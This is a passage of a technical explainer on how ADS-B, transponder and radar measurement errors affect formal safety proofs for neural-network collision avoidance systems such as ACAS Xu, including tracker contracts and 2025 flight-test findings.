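Like NACp, NACv is a 95% figure. An error of 33 ft/s at right angles to the intruder's path changes its apparent direction of travel by about 3 degrees for an intruder flying at 600 ft/s, and by about 10 degrees at 185 ft/s, the intruder's speed in the HorizontalCAS proof. Krish and colleagues found that a heading error of 8.11 degrees, with every other input exact, was enough to lead the prototype networks into a collision, although that threshold is for higher speeds.

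*Uncertainty Quantification on State-Based Conflict Detection and Resolution Algorithms* (Rahman, Ellerbroek and Hoekstra, 2025) studies how position and velocity errors affect two rule-based avoidance methods for drones. The first, which makes the smallest change in velocity that escapes the conflict, performed worse when the aircraft converged slowly or at shallow angles. This makes sense, because a velocity error of 33 ft/s turns a relative velocity of 385 ft/s by about 5 degrees, but turns a relative velocity of 100 ft/s by about 18 degrees. The second, which tries to maximise the distance at closest approach, kept pushing the aircraft apart without reversing and prevented more conflicts. The effect of a velocity error therefore depends heavily on the avoidance logic. The study assumes that errors average out to zero, so it doesn't cover constant biases.

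### Old positions and lost satellite signals

An aircraft keeps moving between measuring its position and transmitting it, and US law allows up to 2.0 seconds for this. The aircraft must correct for any delay beyond 0.6 seconds by projecting the position forward. In the 0.6 seconds that may go uncorrected, an intruder at 600 ft/s travels 360 ft, which is more than the NACp limit. At 600 knots, it travels about 610 ft.

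The delay always puts the reported position behind the aircraft, so in a head-on encounter the intruder appears farther away than it is. If the intruder crosses the ownship's path at a right angle, the delay instead causes a bearing error of about 2 degrees at a range of 10,000 ft. Averaging several reports doesn't reduce the error, because all of them are late.

The correction is fairly accurate. If an aircraft flying at 600 ft/s turns at 3 degrees per second, projecting its position along a straight line for 1.4 seconds puts it only about 30 ft to one side of its true position.

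The loss of satellite signals is a bigger problem. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), jamming can degrade or disable satellite navigation across an area, and some ADS-B systems continue to give corrupted data after the jamming stops. Spoofing, in which an attacker transmits false satellite signals, can produce a wrong position that looks normal. Either can also affect the ownship, and an error in its position shifts the calculated relative position of every intruder it tracks by ADS-B.

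According to the guide, validation should reduce these risks for ACAS Xu. If an intruder's ADS-B data fails validation, the system uses transponder interrogation or radar instead. A proof that covers only ADS-B errors would then no longer apply, because the bearing error could suddenly become much larger.

ADS-B can't detect aircraft that don't broadcast. In the United States, a 1090 MHz receiver also can't pick up aircraft that broadcast on 978 MHz instead, which is allowed except at high altitude. Ground stations can rebroadcast messages from one frequency on the other. ACAS Xu accepts these rebroadcasts, but receives them only within range of such a station.

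### Transponder range and altitude

The ownship measures range by timing the reply from the intruder's transponder. Radio waves travel about 984 ft per microsecond and cover the distance twice, so a timing error of one microsecond changes the range by 492 ft. The transponder waits a standard time before replying, and the ownship subtracts this delay. If the real delay differs from the standard by a quarter of a microsecond, the range is wrong by about 123 ft throughout the encounter. This is about the size of a typical constant range error in Stroeve's simulations, and small compared with the range errors the prototype networks tolerated when all other inputs were exact.

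The measured range is the straight-line distance between the aircraft, but the horizontal logic needs the distance along the ground. If the measured range is 3,000 ft and the intruder is 1,000 ft higher, the horizontal distance is 2,828 ft, or 172 ft less. A modest altitude error therefore has little effect on horizontal range.

Altitude rounding can have a larger effect on tau. Newer transponders report altitude in steps of 25 ft and older ones in steps of 100 ft. EUROCONTROL estimates that about a quarter of the aircraft its Mode S radars observe still use 100 ft steps. Mode S is the newer type of transponder, which ground stations and other aircraft can address individually. The ownship's altitude is available to the nearest foot.

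Rounding to the nearest 100 ft can put an intruder 50 ft too high or too low. For the intruder in the earlier example, which was 500 ft above the ownship and had a tau of 20 seconds, rounding alone can change the estimated tau to anything from 17.5 to 22.5 seconds. Rounding also delays the estimate of vertical speed, because TCAS derives it from the time between altitude steps. At 500 ft per minute, an intruder takes 12 seconds to pass through a 100 ft step, compared with 3 seconds for a 25 ft step. Any altimeter error is in addition to these errors.

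### Why transponder bearings are poor

The ownship estimates bearing from how a reply arrives at its antenna. *TCAS*, a 1994 MIT Lincoln Laboratory article by Burgess, Altman and Wood, reports an accuracy of 1 to 2 degrees under ideal conditions. On a real aircraft, the signal also reflects off the wings, tail, engines and other antennas. In a computer model of a Boeing 727, reflections from the tail caused errors of more than 20 degrees for a signal from directly behind, even with the antenna in the best available position.

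To test the effect of nearby objects, researchers mounted a TCAS antenna on a section of mock fuselage and placed another antenna or a light beside it. They rotated the fuselage in front of a fixed transmitter and compared the measured bearing with the true one. The bearing error rose and fell as the fuselage turned. Moving a radio antenna from 2 ft to 6 ft away made these swings smaller but more frequent. At close to moderate distances, other antennas generally affected the error more than the shape of the airframe did.

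*TCAS III Bearing Error Evaluation* (Burgess and Altman, 1995) separates the persistent errors caused by these reflections from random errors, which come mainly from electronic noise. The random errors are usually a few tenths of a degree, and 1 to 2 degrees at long range. The reflection errors depend on the direction of the incoming signal, so they repeat whenever a signal arrives from the same direction.

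When two aircraft fly straight towards a collision at constant speed, the intruder stays at the same bearing. The reflection error then stays the same too, so averaging a minute of measurements wouldn't remove it.

The bearing error changes when the ownship turns, because the signal then arrives from a different direction relative to the fuselage. If the error varies by ±2 degrees and completes one cycle for every 10 degrees of bearing, a turn of 3 degrees per second can change it by up to 3.8 degrees per second. The intruder may then seem to move across the sky faster than the turn alone would explain. Burgess and Altman found that the tracker they studied was especially sensitive to error cycles of about this length, and much less sensitive to errors that changed slowly or very quickly.

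### What bearing errors did to TCAS III

Engineers have tried to base turn advisories on transponder bearings before. TCAS III, a planned successor to TCAS II, would have added turns to the existing climbs and descents. To decide whether a turn was necessary, it estimated how far apart the aircraft would pass horizontally:

m = r²ω / v

Here m is the miss distance, r is the range, ω is the rate at which the bearing changes, in radians per second, and v is the relative speed. An error in ω therefore causes an error in m that grows with the square of the range. If the relative speed is 1,300 ft/s and the bearing rate is wrong by 0.5 degrees per second, the miss distance is wrong by about 670 ft at a range of 10,000 ft and by nearly 17,000 ft at 50,000 ft.

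Burgess and Altman simulated encounters between aircraft at the same altitude, using errors from the antenna studies. For a typical airliner, TCAS III could have chosen a turn with enough confidence in only 9–15% of cases. Up to 2% of the turns were in the wrong direction because the error made an intruder that would pass safely on one side appear to be passing on the other.

TCAS III also couldn't reliably detect whether a turn was working. When the simulated aircraft didn't follow its advisory, the system should always have changed the advisory, but it did so in only 43% of cases. When the aircraft turned as instructed, the advisory should have stayed the same, but the system changed it in as many as 40% of cases. Burgess and Altman concluded that transponder bearings were too inaccurate to support horizontal advisories adequately.

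The 1994 article had already suggested a way around the problem in a further version, TCAS IV, in which the intruder would send its own position and velocity over a data link. ADS-B now provides this information, which is a large part of why ACAS Xu's turns are practical. Unlike TCAS III, ACAS Xu also has a belief state, which can represent a doubtful bearing as a wide spread of possible positions but can't determine which of them is correct.

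Transponder bearings are still inaccurate. The 2025 guide puts the error on the traffic display at no more than 5 degrees in typical cases but more than 30 degrees in some, and warns pilots not to turn based on the display alone. TCAS II can tolerate such errors because it uses bearing only for the display and to suppress unnecessary alerts, and can order a climb or descent without it.

Stroeve simulated larger errors, with a standard deviation of 12 to 18 degrees. At least two thirds of such measurements would be off by more than 5 degrees, so the two figures can't describe the same errors. Part of the difference may be that the display shows positions after tracking, while Stroeve added the errors before tracking.

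### Aircraft that interrogation misses

Interrogation detects only aircraft with a working transponder. TCAS II and ACAS Xa also can't detect older transponders that support only Mode A, which reports an identity code but no altitude. They can track other aircraft that don't report altitude, but don't issue avoidance advisories against them. ACAS Xu has other sensors that may fill some of these gaps.

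Detection range depends on traffic density. TCAS II and ACAS Xa have a nominal tracking range of 14 nautical miles, or about 85,000 ft. In dense traffic, each unit reduces its transmissions to avoid overloading the shared frequency, which can cut the range to about 4.5 nautical miles, or 27,000 ft. The prototype networks accept intruders up to 60,760 ft away. If ACAS Xu has a similar limit, an intruder tracked only by transponder could first appear at less than half that distance.

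Interrogation can also detect aircraft that aren't there. When technicians test a transponder on the ground with a simulated altitude, collision-avoidance systems on aircraft overhead may detect an intruder at that altitude and even issue an advisory against it. A bound on the measurement error e doesn't cover false or missed aircraft, because it applies only when there is both a true state x and a measurement x + e.

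### Airborne radar

Airborne radar needs no equipment on the intruder, so it can detect aircraft that have neither a transponder nor ADS-B. It measures range from the time an echo takes to return, and direction from the antenna. It can also measure how quickly the range is changing. Like transponder tracking, it has to infer the intruder's sideways speed and heading from a series of positions, but it measures direction more accurately.

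Wu and Lee's *Impact of Airborne Radar Uncertainties on Detect-and-Avoid Systems’ Performance* compares the accuracy that the RTCA radar standard, DO-366, requires with the accuracy a radar achieved in an earlier flight test. In the table, the first figure is a constant bias and the second is the random error, presumably a standard deviation.

| Measurement | Required by DO-366 | Flight test |
|---|---|---|
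| Range | 49 ± 69 ft | 18 ± 33 ft |
| Azimuth (horizontal direction) | 0.5 ± 1.0° | 0 ± 0.4° |
| Elevation (vertical direction) | 0.5 ± 1.0° | 0 ± 0.4° |
| Velocity | 0 ± 6.6 ft/s | 0 ± 6.6 ft/s |

Airborne radar is weak at estimating altitude, which the ownship has to calculate from range and elevation. An elevation error of 1 degree produces an altitude error of about 175 ft at a range of 10,000 ft and 870 ft at 50,000 ft. Even with the flight-test radar, the standard deviation of the altitude error is about 70 ft at 10,000 ft. An NMAC requires a vertical separation of less than 100 ft, so the ownship often can't determine whether a distant intruder is at its own altitude or will pass safely above. The resulting error in tau can cause the controller to select the wrong network.

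For the same reason, Wu and Lee had the remote pilots in their simulations avoid radar-only intruders by turning. They simulated more than 72,000 encounters between slow unmanned aircraft and aircraft without transponders. Sensor error considerably increased the risk of an NMAC and the risk of coming closer than 2,200 ft horizontally and 450 ft vertically, but it had only a minor effect on the number of manoeuvres. Wu and Lee describe the horizontal accuracy of radar and ADS-B as high, but they were judging it against a 2,200 ft radius rather than the 500 ft radius of an NMAC.

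They also point out that the standard's two main requirements were set in different ways. The volume the radar has to cover follows from the time a pilot needs to respond and the distance the aircraft should keep. The accuracy figures came from "rudimentary engineering analysis" and were not derived from the errors an avoidance system can tolerate.

Small unmanned aircraft may only be able to carry short-range radar, so Wu and Lee tried detection radii of 8, 4, 3 and 2 nautical miles. At the highest speeds in their encounters, two aircraft flying head-on close a gap of 2 nautical miles in about 26 seconds. The simulated pilot takes 8 seconds to start a turn after an urgent alert, and 19 seconds after a less urgent one that leaves time to consult air traffic control.

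The HorizontalCAS proof, which succeeded with 24 seconds of straight flight and at least 2,000 ft to spare, gives a rough idea of the range a radar needs. At the speeds in that proof, the sensor would have to detect a head-on intruder at

24 × 385 + 2,000 = 11,240 ft

or about 1.85 nautical miles. A 2-mile radar would just be sufficient, provided that it produced a precise track immediately and the ownship responded without delay. Faster aircraft would need more range.

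A radar can also detect only intruders within its field of view. Wu and Lee's simulated radar covers the full circle around the ownship, but a forward-facing radar would miss an intruder approaching from behind, as in Bak and Tran's tail chase. If that intruder also has no transponder or ADS-B, ACAS Xu cannot detect it with any of these three sources.

### Comparing the sensors with the proofs

The table compares the sensor errors with the error of 5% of range at which the HorizontalCAS proof failed, and with the bearing error of 4.96 degrees that can lead to a collision when the prototype networks are used. It converts every error into a sideways distance because the networks are far more sensitive to bearing than to range. The radar rows combine the bias with two standard deviations of random error. The delay row assumes an intruder crossing at 600 ft/s.

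| Error | In degrees of bearing | Sideways at 10,000 ft | Sideways at 50,000 ft |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Proof: 5% of range** | 2.9° | 500 ft | 2,500 ft |
| **Collision threshold: bearing only** | 4.96° | 865 ft | 4,323 ft |
| ADS-B, legal minimum accuracy (95%) | 1.7° at 10,000 ft, 0.3° at 50,000 ft | 304 ft | 304 ft |
| ADS-B, legal containment radius | 6.9° at 10,000 ft, 1.4° at 50,000 ft | 1,215 ft | 1,215 ft |
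| ADS-B, 0.6-second delay | 2.1° at 10,000 ft, 0.4° at 50,000 ft | 360 ft | 360 ft |
| Transponder, ideal conditions | 2° | 349 ft | 1,745 ft |
| Transponder, upper end of typical | 5° | 872 ft | 4,358 ft |
| Transponder, extreme case | 30° | 5,000 ft | 25,000 ft |
| Radar, DO-366 limit | 2.5° | 436 ft | 2,181 ft |
| Radar, flight test | 0.8° | 140 ft | 698 ft |

The thresholds apply to what the network receives, but most of the sensor figures describe raw measurements. The tracker reduces random errors by combining measurements over time. Averaging ten independent radar readings would cut a random error of 1 degree to about 0.3 degrees but leave the 0.5-degree bias unchanged. The table therefore overstates the radar errors that would reach a network. ACAS Xu also receives finished tracks from the radar rather than raw measurements, so some smoothing happens before the data reach its own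 tracker.

The comparison is fairer for transponder bearings. Their largest errors come from reflections, which averaging doesn't remove while the intruder stays at the same bearing, and the 5-degree figure is for a display that already uses tracked positions. If anything, the comparison with 4.96 degrees understates the effect of transponder errors, because bearing errors also cause heading errors, and about 3 degrees of error in each is then enough.

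The ADS-B containment radius is a better match for the 5% bound than the 95% radius is, because the bound covers every error up to its limit, while the 95% radius leaves out one report in 20. The containment radius fits inside the 5% bound only when the intruder is more than about 24,000 ft away, while the 95% radius fits beyond about 6,000 ft.

Neither threshold separates safe sensors from unsafe ones. The failed proof at 5% doesn't show that a collision would occur. The 4.96-degree figure applies only to the prototype networks at one pair of speeds, so a transponder error of 5 degrees doesn't imply that the standardised ACAS Xu would fail.

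The two distances in the table also favour ADS-B, because its error is roughly constant in feet and so grows in degrees as the intruder approaches. An error of 304 ft equals 4.96 degrees at a range of about 3,500 ft, and an error as large as the containment radius equals 4.96 degrees at about 14,000 ft. In the collisions that Krish and colleagues found, the largest errors tended to occur near the end of the encounter, when an ADS-B position gives the least accurate bearing.

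## What must be true of the tracker for a proof to hold in flight?

A proof that allows for measurement error applies to a real flight only if the tracker's errors stay within the limits that the proof assumes. The full argument combines two statements:

- **Tracker:** the error e_t lies in the set E at every step t of the encounter.
- **Logic:** the aircraft avoid an NMAC from every starting state in X₀, for every sequence of errors in E.

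If both statements are true and the aircraft move as the proof assumes, no encounter that starts in X₀ can end in an NMAC. Engineers call such a pair a contract, because one team can verify the tracker and another the logic.

The tracker and the logic still affect each other. When the ownship turns, its bearing errors change, and those errors affect the next advisory. The argument avoids circularity by moving forward one second at a time. If the error is inside E, the logic proof covers the advisory and the resulting motion, and the tracker's guarantee then applies to the next measurement. The guarantee must therefore hold during every turn the logic can command, not only in straight flight.

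*Compositional Verification for Autonomous Systems with Deep Learning Components* (2018) proposes contracts for the prototype networks. It uses Reluplex to find input regions where a network never gives a particular advisory. A model checker, which explores every state of a system model, could then combine these facts with models of the other components. The tracker's guarantees would still have to be established, and no published study appears to have done that for ACAS Xu.

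Lin and colleagues note that E can always be made large enough to contain every error that occurs in operation, but a larger E makes the analysis more conservative. That can make a proof fail, as the HorizontalCAS proof did with errors of only 5% of range.

### How often can the bound fail?

Accuracy figures for sensors often describe the error that a sensor stays within 95% of the time. If E is that large, and the errors are independent from one second to the next, the chance that the bound holds throughout a 60-second encounter is

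0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046

or about 4.6%. The proof would cover fewer than one encounter in 20.

To keep the chance of any breach below 1 in 10,000, a per-step chance p below about 1.7 in a million is enough, because

P(any breach in 60 steps) ≤ 60p

This inequality holds whether or not the errors are independent. For a normally distributed error in one variable, it sets the bound at about 4.8 standard deviations instead of the 1.96 that contain 95% of errors. For an ADS-B position that just meets the US legal minimum, the radius would grow from 304 ft to about 640 ft, not counting errors caused by equipment faults.

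The 4.6% figure rises if errors persist. If one constant error lasts for the whole encounter, the bound holds throughout in 95% of encounters. If the error changes every ten seconds, there are six independent chances of a breach, and the figure is about 74%. In all these cases, the error exceeds the bound for an average of three seconds per encounter. Independent errors spread those seconds over most encounters, whereas a constant error concentrates them in 5% of encounters, where it exceeds the bound from start to finish.

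A breach removes the guarantee but need not cause a collision. Edwards and Mackay (2018) show why with a simple model in *Determining Required Surveillance Performance for Unmanned Aircraft Sense and Avoid*. The system predicts how far apart the aircraft will pass and manoeuvres to bring the predicted distance up to a target. Suppose the aircraft are on course to collide, the target is 2,000 ft, and the system wrongly predicts that they will pass 1,000 ft apart. The ownship moves only 1,000 ft aside, which is still twice the NMAC limit. If the system instead predicts 1,800 ft, the ownship moves only 200 ft and an NMAC occurs.

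Edwards and Mackay call this an unresolved conflict, because the aircraft would have collided anyway. A manoeuvre can also induce a conflict between aircraft that would have passed safely. In their model, even a large error can cause this only if the aircraft would have passed within the target distance plus the NMAC limit, which is 2,500 ft in this example.

### Why a Kalman filter does not supply the bound

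A Kalman filter outputs a covariance matrix, which gives the expected spread of the error in each variable and the correlations between those errors. Any boundary for E drawn from this matrix leaves some errors out, because the matrix describes a bell curve, whose tails extend without limit.

The matrix can also be wrong. In its standard form, a Kalman filter calculates the matrix from the sensor noise and aircraft motion that its designers assumed, not from how well its predictions match the measurements. Edwards and Mackay give a formula for the simplest case, in which the filter assumes steady motion. If k measurements with standard deviation σ arrive T seconds apart, the standard deviation of the estimated rate of change is

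(σ / T) · √(12 / (k(k² − 1)))

Suppose an intruder flies at 600 ft/s, and each measurement of its sideways position has a standard deviation of 100 ft. After ten measurements at one-second intervals, the formula gives a standard deviation of 11 ft/s for the estimated sideways velocity, or about 1 degree of heading.

But if the intruder was turning at 3 degrees per second throughout, a straight line fitted to those ten positions gives its heading from 4.5 seconds earlier. The heading estimate lags by 13.5 degrees, which is about 13 times the standard deviation that the filter reports and well above the 8.11-degree collision threshold for heading errors alone.

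Practical filters give less weight to old measurements so they can follow turns, but this makes their estimates noisier in straight flight. The uncertainty they report still depends on which manoeuvres the designers expected.

An interval observer would fit the contract better. Lan (2023), in *Safety Monitoring and Alert for Neural Network-Enabled Control Systems*, designs one that calculates guaranteed lower and upper bounds on the state despite disturbances and measurement noise. The guarantee depends on the noise and disturbances staying within assumed limits, so the sensor maker would still have to justify a maximum error.

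### Failures that a position bound does not cover

A bound on position error, even a correct one, covers only intruders that have a track. The HorizontalCAS proof depends on detecting intruders early enough, but a tracker can also lose an intruder after detecting it. The tracker may then coast, continuing to predict the intruder's position without new measurements. If an intruder at 600 ft/s begins a turn of 3 degrees per second just as coasting starts, a straight-line prediction has a lateral error of about 390 ft after 5 seconds and about 1,500 ft after 10.

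If the tracker drops the track, the logic has no intruder to avoid. A proof could allow for this by adding "clear of conflict" to the possible advisories in every cell for a limited number of seconds. The tracker would then have to guarantee that no gap in the track lasts longer than that.

With several intruders, a tracker can also assign a measurement to the wrong one. *Unmanned Aircraft System Sense and Avoid Integrity and Continuity* (Jamoom, 2016) examines a common method that chooses the track whose prediction is nearest to the measurement, with distance measured relative to the expected spread. Suppose two predicted positions are 1,000 ft apart and the combined error along the line between them has a standard deviation of 100 ft. A measurement lands closer to the wrong track about once in 3.5 million measurements. With a standard deviation of 500 ft, this happens 16% of the time. If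 the tracks swap completely, the position error equals the distance between the two aircraft.

Delay can be part of E if it has a known maximum, but it takes up much of the error that E allows. At the closing speed of 385 ft/s in the HorizontalCAS proof, an uncorrected delay of three seconds changes the range by 1,155 ft. This exceeds 5% of the range whenever the intruder is less than about 23,000 ft away. The ownship may also turn by 9 degrees in that time, so a bearing measured relative to its nose before the turn would be off by 9 degrees unless the tracker corrected for it.

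A worst-case proof already allows the error to change arbitrarily every second, so a sudden jump when the tracker switches sources needs no special treatment if E covers the least accurate source. Switching does matter for a proof that assumes a constant bias, because a jump would violate that assumption.

An error in the ownship's heading or position affects its estimate of every intruder it tracks by ADS-B. A heading error of 3 degrees shifts each intruder's bearing and relative heading by 3 degrees, about the size of the worst-case errors that can make the prototype networks fail.

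A one-second error in tau can change which network the system runs. In *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, the system rounds tau down to one of eight values (0, 5, 10, 15, 20, 30, 40 or 60 seconds). If the true tau is 20 seconds and the tracker estimates 19, the system runs the 15-second network. A proof can cover this error by collecting the advisories from every network that the system could run given the possible values of tau.

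The proof also assumes that the true tau falls by exactly one second every second. Suppose an intruder flies level, 500 ft above the ownship and 3,000 ft away horizontally, then starts to descend at 20 ft/s. The aircraft aren't losing vertical separation until the descent starts, when tau becomes 20 seconds. The HorizontalCAS proof introduces new intruders with a short tau only at the edge of the sensing range, so it doesn't cover this encounter even if every measurement is perfect.

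### Deriving tracker requirements from an acceptable risk

Instead of fixing E first, Edwards and Mackay start from the collision risk and work out how accurate the tracker has to be. For sensors that measure angles from the aircraft, such as radar and cameras, they rewrite the relationship that undermined TCAS III in terms of time. The error in the predicted miss distance is approximately

σ_miss = σ_ω · v · t²

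where σ_ω is the standard deviation of the bearing rate in radians per second, v is the closing speed and t is the time to closest approach. With an error of 0.1 degrees per second and a closing speed of 360 knots, the standard deviation is about 950 ft at 30 seconds and 3,800 ft at 60 seconds.

Once a turn is complete, the separation it can create grows in proportion to time t, but without velocity reports the prediction error grows in proportion to t². Acting earlier can therefore increase the risk, because the prediction may be too uncertain to determine which way to turn. ADS-B avoids this problem because it reports velocity, which makes the prediction error grow in proportion to t.

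The tracker also needs time to reach the required accuracy. By the formula for steady motion, a radar with a random bearing error of 1 degree and one measurement per second needs 11 measurements to estimate the bearing rate to within 0.1 degrees per second. The radar must therefore detect an intruder far enough away to take enough measurements before the network uses the estimate.

Edwards and Mackay applied their method to unmanned aircraft flying at 50 to 250 knots among aircraft without transponders. For the same risk, climbs and descents needed angle rates about ten times as accurate as turns did. At 50 knots, with a turn of 1.5 degrees per second and a decision 30 seconds before closest approach, some conflicts remained even with perfect tracking. Their model allows only one decision per encounter, so it can't represent the repeated reversals that caused the HorizontalCAS proof to fail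 with position errors.

Jamoom instead borrows two measures from aircraft landing systems, integrity risk and continuity risk. Integrity risk is the probability that the system fails to detect a hazard that exists. Continuity risk is mainly the probability of a false alert. Jamoom limits the integrity risk for collision avoidance to 1 in a billion, based on FAA guidance for catastrophic failures.

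Suppose two aircraft will pass exactly 500 ft apart. If the prediction error follows a bell curve centred on zero, half of all predictions will be above 500 ft, so a system with a threshold of 500 ft would miss the hazard half the time. Jamoom therefore widens the threshold by k standard deviations. The method does this for the time to closest approach (τ), the horizontal miss distance (r) and the vertical separation (z). An error in any of them can hide the hazard, so the probabilities add up:

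P(missed hazard) ≤ Q(k_τ) + Q(k_r) + Q(k_z) + Q(k_z + 1)

Q(k) is the probability that a normally distributed error exceeds k standard deviations in one direction. The last term covers the case where an intruder at the upper vertical limit appears to be below the lower limit.

If all three k's are equal, a risk of 1 in a billion requires a k of about 6.2. With a standard deviation of 300 ft in the predicted miss distance, the ownship would have to treat every intruder with a predicted miss distance below about 2,350 ft as a threat. Keeping false alerts below 1 in 100,000 for that variable would require a further 4.3 standard deviations beyond that distance, so intruders that would actually pass up to about 3,600 ft away could trigger false alerts more often than that.

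This gives the contract a probability instead of an absolute limit, but the result depends heavily on its assumptions. Jamoom assumes that a wide enough bell curve can cover the real errors, including very rare ones. Confirming this would take an enormous amount of data. The main analysis also uses a Kalman filter based on constant relative velocity. A later chapter allows for acceleration in a straight line but leaves turning intruders to future work.

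### What happened when radar tracks were used in flight

In 2025, FAA-funded flight tests exposed several of these failures. Sagetech Avionics' *Hybrid Onboard and Ground-Based Sensor Integration of ACAS Xr DAA* describes 270 encounters in North Dakota with a prototype of ACAS Xr. ACAS Xr also has an STM, so the results show what can go wrong with this kind of tracker, but they don't show how well ACAS Xu performs.

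The prototype flew on two drones and a Cessna standing in for a drone, while other light aircraft acted as intruders. In some runs, Sagetech withheld the intruder's ADS-B and transponder data so the STM had to rely on radar. In others, Sagetech used ADS-B as a reference for the radar tracks.

| Radar | Share of time with a track | Delay | Altitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeTect (ground) | 29–100%, average about 75% | Typically over 3 s | None |
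| Vantis (ground) | 34–100% | Average 0.5–0.7 s | None |
| EchoFlight (onboard) | Usually tracked within 1 nautical mile ahead | Not reported | Spread over about 2,000 ft |

The standard for ground radar requires a track at least 95% of the time within the relevant airspace. DeTect did not meet this requirement, and Vantis reached 95% in only 6 of the 34 runs that relied on its radar.

Sagetech Avionics compared the radar delays with a 2.3-second limit in the draft ACAS Xr standard. That limit covers time after sensor data reach the system, but most of the measured delay came earlier. The total time from a radar measurement to an advisory could therefore exceed both the measured delay and the limit.

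The test team also had to supply some of the uncertainty information. Sagetech created covariance matrices for the DeTect data and processed the Vantis matrices to make them compatible, but it doesn't report whether the actual errors matched these matrices. DeTect produced a new position only about every three seconds, so the team repeated each one to supply data every second. If a tracker treats the three copies as independent measurements, it underestimates the standard deviation by a factor of about 1.7.

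The missing altitudes are a serious problem for tau. For DeTect, the team filled in the altitude from ADS-B, which would not be available for an intruder that only radar can detect. EchoFlight measured altitude, but its values were spread over about 2,000 ft even when the intruder flew level. For an intruder descending at 20 ft/s, that is a spread of about 100 seconds in tau, which exceeds the 80-second range in HorizontalCAS.

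The STM also created duplicate tracks. In one DeTect run, it had an ADS-B track of the intruder and five radar tracks of the same aircraft at wrong ranges and altitudes. With EchoFlight, the STM's tracks sometimes looked worse than the raw radar data because it started several tracks and let them coast at the same time. Wildfire smoke and ground clutter contributed to the poor results. Tuning and flying higher helped, but Sagetech still found the EchoFlight tracks mostly unusable for avoidance.

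Connecting ACAS Xr to one drone's GPS for the ownship's position interfered with the signal the drone's flight controls needed, so the team installed a separate receiver.

Sagetech nevertheless concluded that the radar data were usually good enough for meaningful advisories. These failures don't contradict that conclusion, because a system can be useful in most encounters without satisfying a contract that must hold every second. In many runs, the turn advisory reversed near the closest approach. Radar error can't be the only explanation, because such reversals also occurred in companion tests without radar.

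### How reliable was ADS-B validation?

Sagetech Avionics' *Airborne Omni-Directional Surveillance* describes that companion series, in which the ownship had a single antenna that couldn't measure bearing. The system accepted an ADS-B report if its horizontal range was within 1,115 ft of the transponder measurement and its altitude was within 100 ft.

This check could supply part of E because it limits the disagreement in range. But it uses no bearing measurement, so even a false position on the opposite side of the ownship would pass if its distance and altitude were right.

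The team tested the check by adding deliberate errors to the intruder's ADS-B position. In one encounter, the system correctly accepted data with a 500 ft error and rejected data with a 1,750 ft error. In several other cases it accepted data outside the limits, and in some it rejected data with no added error. One possible reason for the wrong acceptances is that the system runs two separate checks and accepts the data if either succeeds.

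The STM also sometimes kept using ADS-B after validation had failed. Sagetech Avionics recommends considering transponder tracking in such cases when it is available. A contract that relies on validation would have to require this; otherwise, a position the system had already rejected could still determine the advisory. The tests also found unexpected gaps in ADS-B data and rapid switching between surveillance modes. All the tests used version 4 of the ACAS Xr software, and Sagetech recommends repeating them with version 5, which fixes some of the problems with advisories.

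### What the closed-loop studies assume

The table lists what the main closed-loop studies of horizontal networks require from the tracker. "Exact" means the logic receives the true value. The last row covers the search that found the smallest errors known to lead the prototype networks into a collision.

| Study | Position | Velocity | Tau | Detection | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Julian and Kochenderfer, HorizontalCAS proof | Exact | Exact; fixed speeds | Exact countdown | By tau = 80 s, or at the edge of the 50,000 ft range | None |
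| Julian and Kochenderfer, failed proof with sensor error | Within 5% of range along each axis | Exact; fixed speeds | Exact countdown | Same | None |
| Clavière and colleagues | Exact | Exact; fixed speeds | Always 0 | At 8,000 ft | Advisory takes effect 1 s after measurement |
| Bak and Tran | Exact, then rounded in the proofs | Exact, then rounded in the proofs; many speeds | Always 0, or exact countdown | Beyond 60,760 ft | None |
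| Manzanas Lopez and colleagues | Exact | Exact; fixed speeds in each case | Always 0 | At least 100 s before a collision on the original courses | None; new advisory every 2 s |
| Smallest-error search | Bounded error in range and bearing | Bounded heading error; exact, fixed speeds | Exact | Before the first turn | None |

None of these studies allows for an error in tau, and all of them assume a single, uninterrupted track that always belongs to the right aircraft. The ground radars in the ACAS Xr tests often failed to provide such a track.

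The detection assumptions differ widely. A radar with a range of 2 nautical miles (about 12,150 ft) could detect an intruder before it reaches the starting point in the study by Clavière and colleagues, but only long after it passes the starting point in the study by Bak and Tran.

For an intruder with no reliable altitude, a designer could remove tau from the contract by assuming the intruder is always at the ownship's altitude and running only the networks for tau = 0. A proof of horizontal separation for those networks would then hold at any true intruder altitude, but the ownship would also turn to avoid aircraft that would have passed safely above or below it.
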